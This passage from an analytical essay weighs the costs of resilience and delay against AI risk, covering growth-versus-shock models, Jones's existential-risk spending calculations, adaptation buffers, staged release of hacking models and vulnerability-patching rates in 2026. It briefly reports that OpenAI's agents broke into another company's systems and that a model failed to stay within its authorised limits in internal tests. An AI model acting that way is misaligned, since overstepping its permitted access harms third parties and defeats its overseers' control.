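A has the higher expected growth, at 0.98 × 1.03 + 0.02 × 0.5 − 1, or 1.94% a year, against 1.85% for B. But growth along a typical path, in which two years out of every hundred bring a shock, is about 1.5% a year for A and 1.8% for B. These typical-path figures come from multiplying the yearly growth factors together instead of adding them, because each year's growth builds on what the previous years have left.

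The table shows where each society ends up after a century if it starts with a wealth of 1:

| Shocks in 100 years | Chance | Wealth of A | Wealth of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 19.2 | 9.7 |
| 1 | 27% | 9.3 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 27% | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 18% | 2.2 | 4.6 |

A has a higher average than B, 6.8 against 6.3, but about three-quarters of A's average comes from centuries with one shock or none. B finishes ahead in 60% of centuries and in about 90% of thousand-year periods. After losing half its wealth, A needs 23 years of normal growth to recover, while B needs ten years to recover from losing a fifth.

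People disagree about which figure should guide the choice. The case for the typical path goes back to 1956, when John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how a gambler with favourable odds should size repeated bets to make his money grow fastest in the long run. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that finishing ahead most of the time isn't the same as being better off. Someone who would accept many poor centuries for a small chance of an extremely rich one has no reason to choose B.

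Samuelson was right that the mathematics alone doesn't settle the question. Kelly's rule suits people for whom each doubling of wealth is worth the same, and those for whom each further doubling is worth less should be more cautious. The answer also depends on whether the risk can be shared. If a hundred countries like A had shocks at different times, they could cover one another's losses, and each would grow at close to the average rate. An investor who owns shares in a thousand firms is in a similar position. But if an AI-enabled pandemic hits every country in the same year, none can cover the others' losses, and the typical path is a better guide than the average.

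B's protection is worth giving up at most 0.6 percentage points of normal growth if judged by the average, and almost 1 point if judged by the typical path. The two methods disagree only when the growth given up falls between these limits. B gives up 0.7 points, so only the typical path favours it. At 0.3 points, both methods would favour B.

Most of the measures described so far take a share of income without slowing growth, so even 0.3 points would be a high cost for them. B's cost is higher still. There is a 36% chance that no shock comes in the first fifty years, in which case B would be 29% poorer than A with no visible benefit.

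### A small advantage in the AI race

Jackson makes a related argument that resilience is a competitive advantage. In Jackson's illustration, one side wins the race to advanced AI and starts collecting its benefits. The runner-up gets the same technology later but handles AI incidents slightly better, so its incident costs are 5% lower. Assuming neither side's costs change over time, the runner-up eventually overtakes the winner.

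He gives no amounts for the benefits and costs, so suppose that AI brings each side benefits of 100 a year and that incidents cost the winner 95. The winner keeps 5 a year. The runner-up's incidents cost 90.25, so it keeps 9.75. If the runner-up starts k years late, its total net benefit matches the winner's about 2.05k years after the winner began. With a ten-year delay, it catches up after about twenty and a half years.

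That is remarkably quick for a 5% advantage, because incident costs cancel out nearly all the benefits. If incidents cost the winner only 50, the runner-up takes 21 years to make up a one-year delay, and if they cost 20, it takes 81 years. Jackson acknowledges this. He expects resilience to matter most in futures where AI does a lot of damage, and he thinks the incidents so far have cost fairly little.

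Jackson also considers a future in which incidents cost more than AI brings in. With costs of 105, the winner loses 5 a year and the runner-up gains 0.25. He adds in a note that the winner's incidents may harm the runner-up while it waits. If those incidents cost the runner-up 10 a year for five years, it starts 50 in debt. It would overtake the winner within another five years but need 200 years to break even. The winner may be unable to end its losses by giving up AI if the harm comes from other people's systems, but a firm that loses money on its own AI agents can switch them off.

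The comparison leaves out the price of resilience. Manual fallbacks, for example, cost money to maintain, but the runner-up in Jackson's illustration gets its lower incident costs for free. With annual benefits of 100 and incident costs of 95, cutting those costs by 5% saves 4.75 a year. If the runner-up pays 2 a year for that saving, it takes 2.8k years to make up a delay of k years, instead of 2.05k. If it pays 4, it takes 7.7k years. If it pays 4.75 or more, it never catches up. The break-even formula gives the same limit, with an expected loss of 95 and a measure that averts 5% of it.

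Jackson's model shows that a small advantage can matter over a long period, but not that resilience is cheap enough to provide one. It also assumes that the winner doesn't copy the runner-up. Hospitals and power companies can learn from a rival country's drills, and many measures, such as limits on how fast an AI agent can act, are easy to imitate. A country would still be right to adopt them, but it shouldn't count on being the only one. However, the runner-up may avoid some of what the winner spent on developing the technology. Jackson points out that such spending could already amount to hundreds of billions of dollars a year in the United States.

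### How much growth is worth a risk of extinction?

All of this assumes that society survives the shock. Economists have also studied existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Spending against extinction has to go mostly to prevention, since nobody would be left to rebuild afterwards. But economists face the same question of how much income or growth people should give up.

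Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long people should use an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. Another year of use makes everyone's consumption 10% higher. To compare that gain with the risk to their lives, Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of losing something worth six years' consumption is equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so people should keep using the AI.

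They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. As people get richer, they have more to lose, and extra money is worth less to them. How soon they should stop depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls, which economists measure with γ. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

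With γ = 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much as today, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the accumulated risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start under either value of γ. Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up", and they illustrate how sensitive the answer is to the level of risk.

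In a second model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt the AI. Without it, growth is 2% a year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting:

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ = 2, a society should reject an increase in growth from 2% to 10% if it came with more than a 4.9% chance of extinction. Even infinite consumption would justify only a slightly higher risk, because there is a limit to how good more consumption can make a life.

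Longer lives have a much larger effect. If the AI also cures enough diseases to halve the death rate, people with γ = 2 should accept a risk of up to 29%. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction are "in the same units" because both change how long people can expect to live. He acknowledges that many people think a 10% chance that everyone dies is worse than the certainty that 10% die. His model treats the two as equally bad, and adopting these people's view would lower the acceptable risk.

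In the model, the choice is between using AI as it is and not using it. Jones points out that spending on safety might lower the risk, a possibility he examines in a later paper.

### How much should people spend on the risk?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly because people limited their economic activity, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those who caught it or were at risk. American agencies value an average life at around $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. If a risk from AI of that size is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to avoid it looks reasonable, provided it works.

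The formal model assumes that:

- AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction at the end of a ten-year period if nobody spends anything on safety.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- A full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- People care only about their own lives, each worth about 180 years of average consumption.

Jones finds that optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. With half the initial risk, optimal spending is 8.3%. He then runs 10 million simulations that vary the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the other inputs. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP across these runs. It is at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in 33%, usually because the risk is very low or spending does little to reduce it.

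These percentages look too high on the paper's own assumptions. Ten years at 15.8% adds up to about 1.6 years of income. In return, the risk falls by a third of a percentage point, and a third of a percent of 180 years' consumption is 0.6 years. People would give up more than twice what they gained. The equation seems to count one year of lost consumption when people lose it for ten.

Counting the cost of all ten years of spending changes the conclusion. With Jones's other baseline values, even the first dollar isn't worth spending unless the risk of extinction is above roughly 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though those estimates aren't for a single decade. Very large spending is therefore justified only if the risk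 is closer to the researchers' estimates than to the 1% in his baseline, or if safety work is more effective than he assumes. Nobody knows what spending a year's entire GDP would do for AI safety, but the first few billion dollars could quite possibly be more effective than he assumes, because the cheapest and most useful projects would presumably come first.

### Can growth make people safer?

In Jones's growth model, a society that does without AI is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that the world already contains dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons, so a society that stops developing technology is still at risk. They argue that development can reduce the total risk by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making people rich enough to want more safety.

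Total risk depends on how long a society is exposed to a danger. For example, a society might face a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year until it develops a technology that removes the danger. If that takes 100 years, the total risk is 9.5%. Developing everything twice as fast cuts the exposure to 50 years and the total risk to 4.9%.

The effect of wealth rests on the same idea as Jones's value of life. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls it a "pivot to safety", in which people give up more growth for a better chance of survival as they get richer. The yearly risk may then rise while a society is developing dangerous technologies and fall once it can afford to deal with them. Economists call this a Kuznets curve. A society in the middle of the curve may be safer in the long run if it gets through faster, even though this raises the risk in the short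 run.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, a society that slows down gives up income and also increases its total risk. The main exceptions, given in an earlier version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), are that acceleration can raise total risk if policy fails badly enough or if going faster is itself dangerous.

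AI may well be one of those exceptions. Suppose the society in the example also has to pass through one dangerous transition, such as its first use of AI systems more capable than people, with a 2% chance of catastrophe. Developing everything twice as fast still lowers the total risk, from 11.3% to 6.8%. But if the faster pace raises the risk of the transition to 7%, the total is 11.5%, and the slower path is slightly safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 result is also about speeding up all technologies equally, so it doesn't cover a society that speeds up AI but leaves disease surveillance and software repair at their old pace.

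Critics have questioned whether wealth would make people safer. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum discussed an early draft of Aschenbrenner's model under the title *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. One argued that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and that they may keep doing so however rich they become. Another thought that if growth stopped, the yearly risk should gradually fall rather than stay constant. That seems plausible, since people could keep learning to manage the technologies they already had.

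According to the forum post *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the early model ties risk to how much people consume, although new technology is the more likely source of danger. Without that tie, there is much less reason to expect the risk to fall again. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add that the risk can fail to fall if people recognise the danger too late or don't coordinate. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the risk depends on market structure and institutions as well as on the technology. Even Aschenbrenner allowed in his early version that catastrophe might be unavoidable if the risk grows fast enough with the economy and research runs into diminishing returns.

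The argument is most convincing as a warning that giving up growth does not always make a society safer. A country that funds resilience by cutting vaccine research may end up with less growth and less safety. The argument is much less convincing as a reason to expect protection without anyone deciding to pay for it. In these models, the risk falls because rich people choose to spend more on safety. Society B in the earlier example has already made that choice.

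### Should later people count for less?

A billion-dollar loss fifty years from now counts as about $230 million today at a discount rate of 3%, and about $610 million at 1%. One objection to discounting at all is that it treats people who live later as if they mattered less, although they will suffer just as much from a blackout or a pandemic.

Economists discount future benefits for two reasons. People may care less about what happens later, which is hard to defend when the loss falls on somebody else. They may also expect later generations to be richer, so that a dollar will mean less to them. The second reason is better, but it can fail when a shock hits, which is when the protection is needed. After twenty good years, society A is 81% richer than when it started. If the shock then comes, A is about 10% poorer than when it started, and a dollar means more to its people than it did to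 their parents.

The much-debated choice of discount rate has a fairly small effect on what ordinary resilience measures are worth, because the measures wear out. If they depreciate by 5% a year, the most worth paying up front in the first example is 1.67% of GDP at a discount rate of 1% and 0.83% at 7%. That is a factor of two, while estimates of the chance of the shock can differ by a factor of ten or a hundred.

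Counting future generations can determine whether spending to prevent extinction is worthwhile. Jones estimates that if people count just one future generation as large as today's, the value they have at stake triples, and the best level of spending rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. When the calculation includes the cost of all ten years of spending, counting that generation raises the best level at a 1% risk from zero to about 2.5% of GDP a year.

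But concern for future generations can also be used to defend taking a large risk of extinction. In Jones's growth model, a discount rate close to zero lowers the acceptable risk if AI only raises consumption. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, even with γ = 3, because so many future people would benefit from the longer lives. Most readers will take this as a reason to distrust the model at such low discount rates.

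Shulman and Thornley answer the objection differently in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. They argue that governments don't need to settle how much future people count, because standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more against catastrophes. They also warn that an argument based on the value of all future people would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, which a democratic government could not impose. This reply works well for measures that are cheap and likely to succeed, such as monitoring for new diseases. It is weaker for very expensive measures, where present lives alone may not justify the cost, as in the corrected version of Jones's calculation.

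### Protection that invites more risk

The other common objection is that people take more risks when they feel protected. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to compulsory car safety devices by driving more dangerously, which cancelled out the lives the devices saved. Others have disputed how large the effect was. Similarly, a hospital with good backups might hand more of its work to AI agents.

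The break-even formula can take this into account. If exposure to the shock rises by a fraction b, the share of the loss that the measure really averts is

1 − (1 − e)(1 + b).

In the first example, e was 25%. If the country exposes itself to 10% more risk because its people feel protected, the measure averts 17.5% of the loss, and the yearly ceiling falls from 0.1% of GDP to 0.07%. With 20% more exposure, it falls to 0.04%. A third more exposure cancels the protection completely. The smaller the share of the loss a measure averts, the less extra exposure it takes to cancel it.

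But people who take more risk usually gain something from it. If the hospital's AI agents let it treat more patients, those patients belong in the calculation too. A hospital that understands the chance of an extra breakdown, and bears all the consequences of one, may be right to use its protection to take more risk. It then has as many breakdowns as before but provides more care, which can be a better use of the money than having fewer breakdowns and providing the same amount of care.

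This defence fails when the extra risk falls on somebody else. An AI company might release a riskier model because hospitals have become better at dealing with attacks. The company gets the revenue, while the hospitals pay for the backups and end up no safer. Taxpayers who fund the backups could reasonably ask that the company's release standards not be lowered.

The effect also depends on whether people notice they are protected. The manager who decides how much work to give AI agents knows whether the hospital has rehearsed working without them. She probably doesn't know whether the city tests its sewage for new viruses, so the testing is unlikely to make her less careful.

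## Would slowing AI down buy resilience?

Society can protect itself by delaying AI as well as by spending money. Suppose an AI company waits six months before releasing a model that is good at breaking into computers. Hospitals can use that time to repair their software and practise working with paper records. But the company loses six months of sales, and everyone who wanted the model for honest work has to wait.

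The hospitals gain only if the delay holds and they use the time to prepare. If a rival releases a similar model after two months, the company still bears the losses of a six-month delay, but the hospitals have had only two months to prepare. If the hospitals spend the delay on other things, they are just as exposed when it ends.

### Adaptation buffers

The idea of an adaptation buffer comes from *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. The buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. During that time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

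Toner expects every such buffer to end, because any fixed level of capability gets cheaper to reach, as GPT-3's did. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop a couple of years later. She compares keeping such a capability away from terrorists to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needs less uranium every year. In that world, inspectors would eventually have to check anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

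Toner would therefore use the time to prepare instead of trying to keep the capability scarce forever. Speaking as a non-expert, she suggests measures such as training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models' capabilities into ordinary security software, and stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic.

Defenders have a buffer between the first credible warning of an AI capability and its wide release. Developers can lengthen it by delaying release, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier. If people believe the forecast, making it six months sooner gives defenders as much time as a six-month delay, and no company has to hold back a product. In early 2025, Toner thought AI companies' own tests already gave clear enough warning of models that could help novices make known pathogens, so the buffer for that capability had begun.

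She also says the strategy could fail if someone discovers a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, because the buffer would then end without warning. It could also fail if several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil. She is much less confident that adaptation would help against loss of control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

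### Releasing later, training later or defending faster

In a staged release, defenders can use a new model while attackers can't. If developers slow down training instead, nobody has the model yet, and defenders have to prepare with older tools.

The difficulty with staged release is deciding whom to admit. Suppose that one in every 2,000 applicants who pass an identity check intends to misuse the model. If a company admits 50 organisations, there is a 2.5% chance that at least one of them is malicious. If it admits 5,000, the chance is 92%. But a small group leaves out most hospitals and water companies. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that OpenAI has argued for wider access, so that governments and large organisations are not the only ones with such tools. A company that runs the model on its own computers can at least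 cut off a customer who misuses it, but it can't do so once people have downloaded the model.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would put more effort into speeding up defence. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued for defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", which means developing technologies that make protecting people easier than attacking them. Examples are air filtering against airborne disease and software that programmers can mathematically prove is secure. He wants these technologies to be decentralised, so that people can be safe without giving one government or company power over everyone else.

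Buterin added a fallback in *d/acc: one year later* (2025), in case making people legally liable for the harm their AI does is not enough. Governments would prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial-scale AI chips would need weekly permission from several international bodies to keep running. Each permission would apply to all the chips or to none, so no country could switch off only its rivals.

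This delay would be harder to undercut than a voluntary pause, because rivals would lose their computing power too. But chip makers would have to install the controls years in advance, and people could still run existing models on smaller machines. Defenders would also lose most of the computing power they use to search for flaws, so they would have to do more of their preparation without AI.

### What companies held back in 2026

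In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to put Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, on general sale. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could fix important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports about 50 partners in late May, and the Cloud Security Alliance reports that the programme later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. In October, Anthropic gave more vetted security teams access to models with reduced safeguards, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

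In February, OpenAI started checking the identities of security workers who wanted fewer restrictions. By April, it was expanding access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). Axios reported on 1 September that OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use the full hacking abilities of its new model, GPT-6 Astra. In November, the company introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work. OpenAI rates it "Critical", and Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) says only approved customers can use it at first.

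OpenAI also slowed training. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported on 18 August. It held back its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. In September, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

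The losses from these delays are hard to estimate from outside. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended slower development with the words "Pacing will be well worth this cost", according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later acknowledged that the September pause had hurt OpenAI's competitive position.

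The pauses gave OpenAI time to improve its own controls, which could prevent another break-in by its agents. They did much less to help a hospital prepare for another developer's model. Glasswing and OpenAI's access programmes are closer to what Toner had in mind, because they give outside defenders a head start.

### What defenders did with the time

OpenAI calls this head start the "defender's window". In its 21 October blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company asks governments to require developers, hosts and users of AI models to secure the systems they control. It also wants defenders to deal with decades-old problems, including weak access controls and underfunded maintenance and recovery.

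Companies have been much better at finding flaws than at getting people to fix them. Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by 22 May, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and patching them was now the bottleneck. The security company VulnCheck has since followed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws. The table compares VulnCheck's counts with the May figures from the Cloud Security Alliance and with two smaller projects described in OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. VulnCheck's counts come from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and an earlier post.

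| Project | Flaws reported | Fixes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, reports to open-source projects by 22 May | 1,596 | 97 |
| Anthropic's ledger, September | 26,153 | 202 |
| Anthropic's ledger, 9 November | 37,966 | 217 |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 4 | 4 |
| CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team | 6 | 6 |

By November, the ledger listed fixes for only 0.6% of the findings. Between September and November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. The security expert Bruce Schneier had already remarked in May on how few fixes there were. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the data "fishy" and criticised Anthropic for withholding details.

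The true number of fixes is probably higher. When VulnCheck wrote its September post, Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, each time in bulk, so some fixes may be missing. Partners may also have fixed flaws in their own software without announcing it. Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, far more than the ledger contains, and outsiders can't count how many of those the partners fixed.

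Some of the findings also need no fix. VulnCheck counts about 1,650 duplicates and 419 withdrawals in the ledger. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Someone still had to read those 19, and in many open-source projects that person is a volunteer.

Companies with paid security staff have done better. Microsoft shipped more than 5,100 security fixes from January to mid-November 2026, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). OpenAI assigned more than 250 people to search its own systems and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Its account of that work, *The defender's window is closing*, also describes a gap between accepting fixes into the code and running them on the company's machines. That gap can last for months at a small hospital.

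Finding flaws has become cheap in comparison. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to build working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, in The Vanguard USA, puts the cost of the search at $1.2 million, which is about $1,270 per flaw. OpenAI also found 81 serious flaws in Firefox. The Vanguard USA relays a report that developers have patched everything, while Help Net Security says that Mozilla has released fixes for many of the Firefox flaws.

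OpenAI has made the largest commitment so far, $1 billion for subsidised access to its security models, which it wants defenders to use within six months. Water and electricity companies are among its priorities. The access should help them find and check flaws and draft patches. It won't by itself pay for a second technician at a water company that has only one, or for the hours when staff have to run the pumps by hand.

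### How much difference do a few months make?

A simple model shows how the length of a delay and the speed of repair work together. If defenders fix a fraction f of the remaining flaws each month, the share left after t months is (1 − f)ᵗ. The last column adds a year to the first delay:

| Fixed each month | Left after 4 months | Left after 6 months | Left after 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 74% | 44% |
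| 20% | 41% | 26% | 3% |
| 50% | 6% | 2% | almost none |

Defenders who fix 5% of their remaining flaws each month need more than 17 months to make the progress that those fixing 20% make in four. If Anthropic's ledger were complete, defenders would be fixing well below 0.1% of the flaws in it each month, and at that rate even an extra year would make almost no difference.

A longer delay helps most when defenders work at a moderate speed. Suppose the flaws would cause $10 billion in damage if attackers got a powerful model today, and the damage falls in proportion to the flaws that are left. Extending the delay from four months to six prevents about $1.5 billion of damage if defenders fix 20% of the remaining flaws each month. It prevents about $800 million at 5%, because they fix few flaws in the extra two months, and about $500 million at 50%, because they have already fixed most of the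 flaws by the fourth month.

In real software, programmers keep adding new flaws. If they add 2% of the original number each month and defenders fix 5% of those remaining, the total never falls below 40% of its starting level. If defenders fix 20%, it levels off at 10%.

Damage may also fall more slowly than the number of flaws, since an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a hospital has ten serious flaws, and each remaining flaw has an independent 20% chance of being fixed each month. After four months, each flaw has a 59% chance of being gone, but the chance that all ten are gone is about half a percent. The hospital should therefore use part of the delay to separate its networks and rehearse restoring its records, which will help limit the damage whichever flaw the attacker finds.

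Defenders can choose which flaws to fix first. According to Hackaday, researchers catalogued roughly 95,000 flaws in 2026, of which only about 200 had reached the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use. That list is a good place to start, but it includes only flaws that attackers have already used, and they are exploiting new ones faster. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports Google's finding that at least one group no longer needs a person to turn a newly released patch into a working attack. Releasing a patch can therefore endanger anyone who is slow to install it.

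Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now offers some customers patches that AI agents wrote and its engineers haven't finished testing. Customers who accept them are protected sooner but risk a patch that breaks something. A longer delay before attackers get the best models would make that choice less urgent.

### How long can a restriction hold?

If Anthropic or OpenAI holds back a model, defenders gain time only until another developer releases an equally capable one. If the company waits a year but an equally capable open-weight model appears after four months, defenders get four months. The company bears the cost of the other eight months without giving defenders any more time.

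In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say that publicly available models trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most. OpenAI takes a similar view of cyber capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). OpenAI sells tools to defenders, so it benefits when they feel hurried. Kapoor and Narayanan have no such product, and they are arguing against the kind of restriction OpenAI practises.

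The gap between frontier and open models varies by task. In *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, the security company Hacktron describes testing how quickly models could adapt an attack on PHP, a programming language behind many websites, to a new target. Frontier models took hours, and the open models it tested failed. Hacktron expects that difference to narrow. One test on one flaw is weak evidence, but it suggests that a general estimate of a few months could overstate the lag for some kinds of attack and understate it for others.

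Restrictions also slow down defenders who can't get access. Max Justicz, an engineer who looks for flaws as a hobby, told the journalist Tim Fernholz that he had used an OpenAI model to find a serious flaw in Ubuntu within two hours. He also thought OpenAI had recently made the model available to him worse at such work. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that security workers complain that attackers can meanwhile use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Justicz had only uploaded a photo of his driving licence to join the programme, so the check may inconvenience honest researchers without doing much to stop criminals.

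### The case for resilience first

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should put resilience ahead of non-proliferation, which they call brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, the restriction fails everywhere at once, and the damage is greater if people relied on it instead of preparing.

Kapoor and Narayanan also expect that keeping AI in few hands would be difficult and require intrusive controls. Keeping nuclear weapons in few hands has taken inspections, treaties, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though bomb makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI developers face no comparable physical bottleneck, because the main techniques are public. A government serious about enforcement would have to license open-weight models, and might end up controlling what researchers can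 publish or where they can work. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the United States once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online commerce.

Their preferred precedent is the response to computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine and did billions of dollars in damage. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at patching, but nobody restricted access to computers. Programmers also built "fuzzers", which feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers found far more flaws than any person could. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained more than attackers because they had better access to the systems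 they were testing.

This is a strong case against trying to withhold a capability permanently, but a weaker one against delaying it for a few months. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that attackers had the advantage for a while after worms appeared, and that teenagers brought down some of the largest websites. They accept that government intervention might have reduced the harm then, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. They also regard American export controls on chips as a modest measure. In practice they are close to Toner, who supports limited delays but wants most of the effort to go into preparation.

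Even four months is enough for some useful work. A hospital can make offline backups, print paper forms and install patches for the flaws that criminals use most. A vaccine factory or a new control system for a power grid takes years, so a short delay does little for either unless work on it is already under way. The head start also matters because others will find many of the same flaws. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen several security bugs found first by an AI tool and later, independently, by a different researcher.

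### Slowing down together

Defenders would have more time if all the leading developers slowed down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace at the frontier to gain "an extra year or two". At the repair rates in the table, adding a year to a four-month buffer would cut the share of flaws remaining from 41% to 3% in the faster case and from 81% to 44% in the slower one.

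But a slowdown at the frontier can shorten defenders' head start if open-weight developers don't join in. Suppose the leading companies are six months ahead and stop training for two months. If open-weight developers keep working at their usual speed, the next dangerous capability becomes widely available on the same date as before, but defenders get it two months later. Their head start shrinks from six months to four. If open-weight developers depend heavily on copying the leaders, they will slow down too, and the head start will stay about the same.

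The leading companies therefore need an agreement that covers their followers. In their post discussing the September pause, Altman and Brockman proposed shared capability thresholds that no developer would cross before showing that it had sufficient safeguards. They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. People Matters explains that common rules would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones.

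Perplexity may be a poor measure of particular dangers, though it is easy to compare. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra, did better than Astra on most security tasks. Specialised training can evidently make a model much better at hacking without making it much better at predicting text in general. A workable agreement would have to test for dangerous skills directly, including in models that companies use only internally. Lawfare warns that rules aimed at public release would miss those models.

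Politics may be a bigger obstacle than measurement. President Trump rejected calls to slow down because he said the United States has to stay ahead of China, and Business Today quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI, wins". A Chinese leader who believes this has no reason to wait either. Even a government that would welcome a joint slowdown may refuse to go first.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a strategy that does not depend on such an agreement. They worry about a race to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, because a state that expects the winner to gain a lasting advantage may take dangerous risks to get there first. Their strategy borrows from the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The United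 States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid a disaster no matter who was ahead.

Under the Rideout strategy, a country neither tries to win the AI race nor restricts the pace of AI. This is easier to adopt than a joint slowdown because a country can begin alone and keep using new models. The strategy is mainly a plan for avoiding conflict between states, so a hospital worried about criminals would need other help. It also doesn't provide the extra months that a slowdown could, so defenders who now fix 5% of their flaws a month would have to work faster to make up for the lost time.

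## Does living through small failures make society stronger?

Letting defenders learn from real failures while the failures are still small can help them work faster. A hospital that switches off its records for a morning chooses its own harm and can stop at any time. It is much more controversial to allow a new technology into general use before anyone knows it is safe and rely on people to learn from the damage.

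### The case for trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky thought that people usually become safer by making mistakes and learning how to recover in better shape, though he accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm. He called the alternative anticipation, in which a central authority predicts dangers and stops them before they do damage. Banning the sale of a drug is an example of anticipation, whereas a drug industry that can invent treatments for new diseases is a source of resilience.

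Wildavsky argued that anticipation is the better strategy only under strict conditions. Officials have to know what the danger is, when it will come, how to stop it and how much prevention it takes, and then they have to carry out that prevention. Even if they have an independent 80% chance of getting each of these five things right, they get all five right only about a third of the time.

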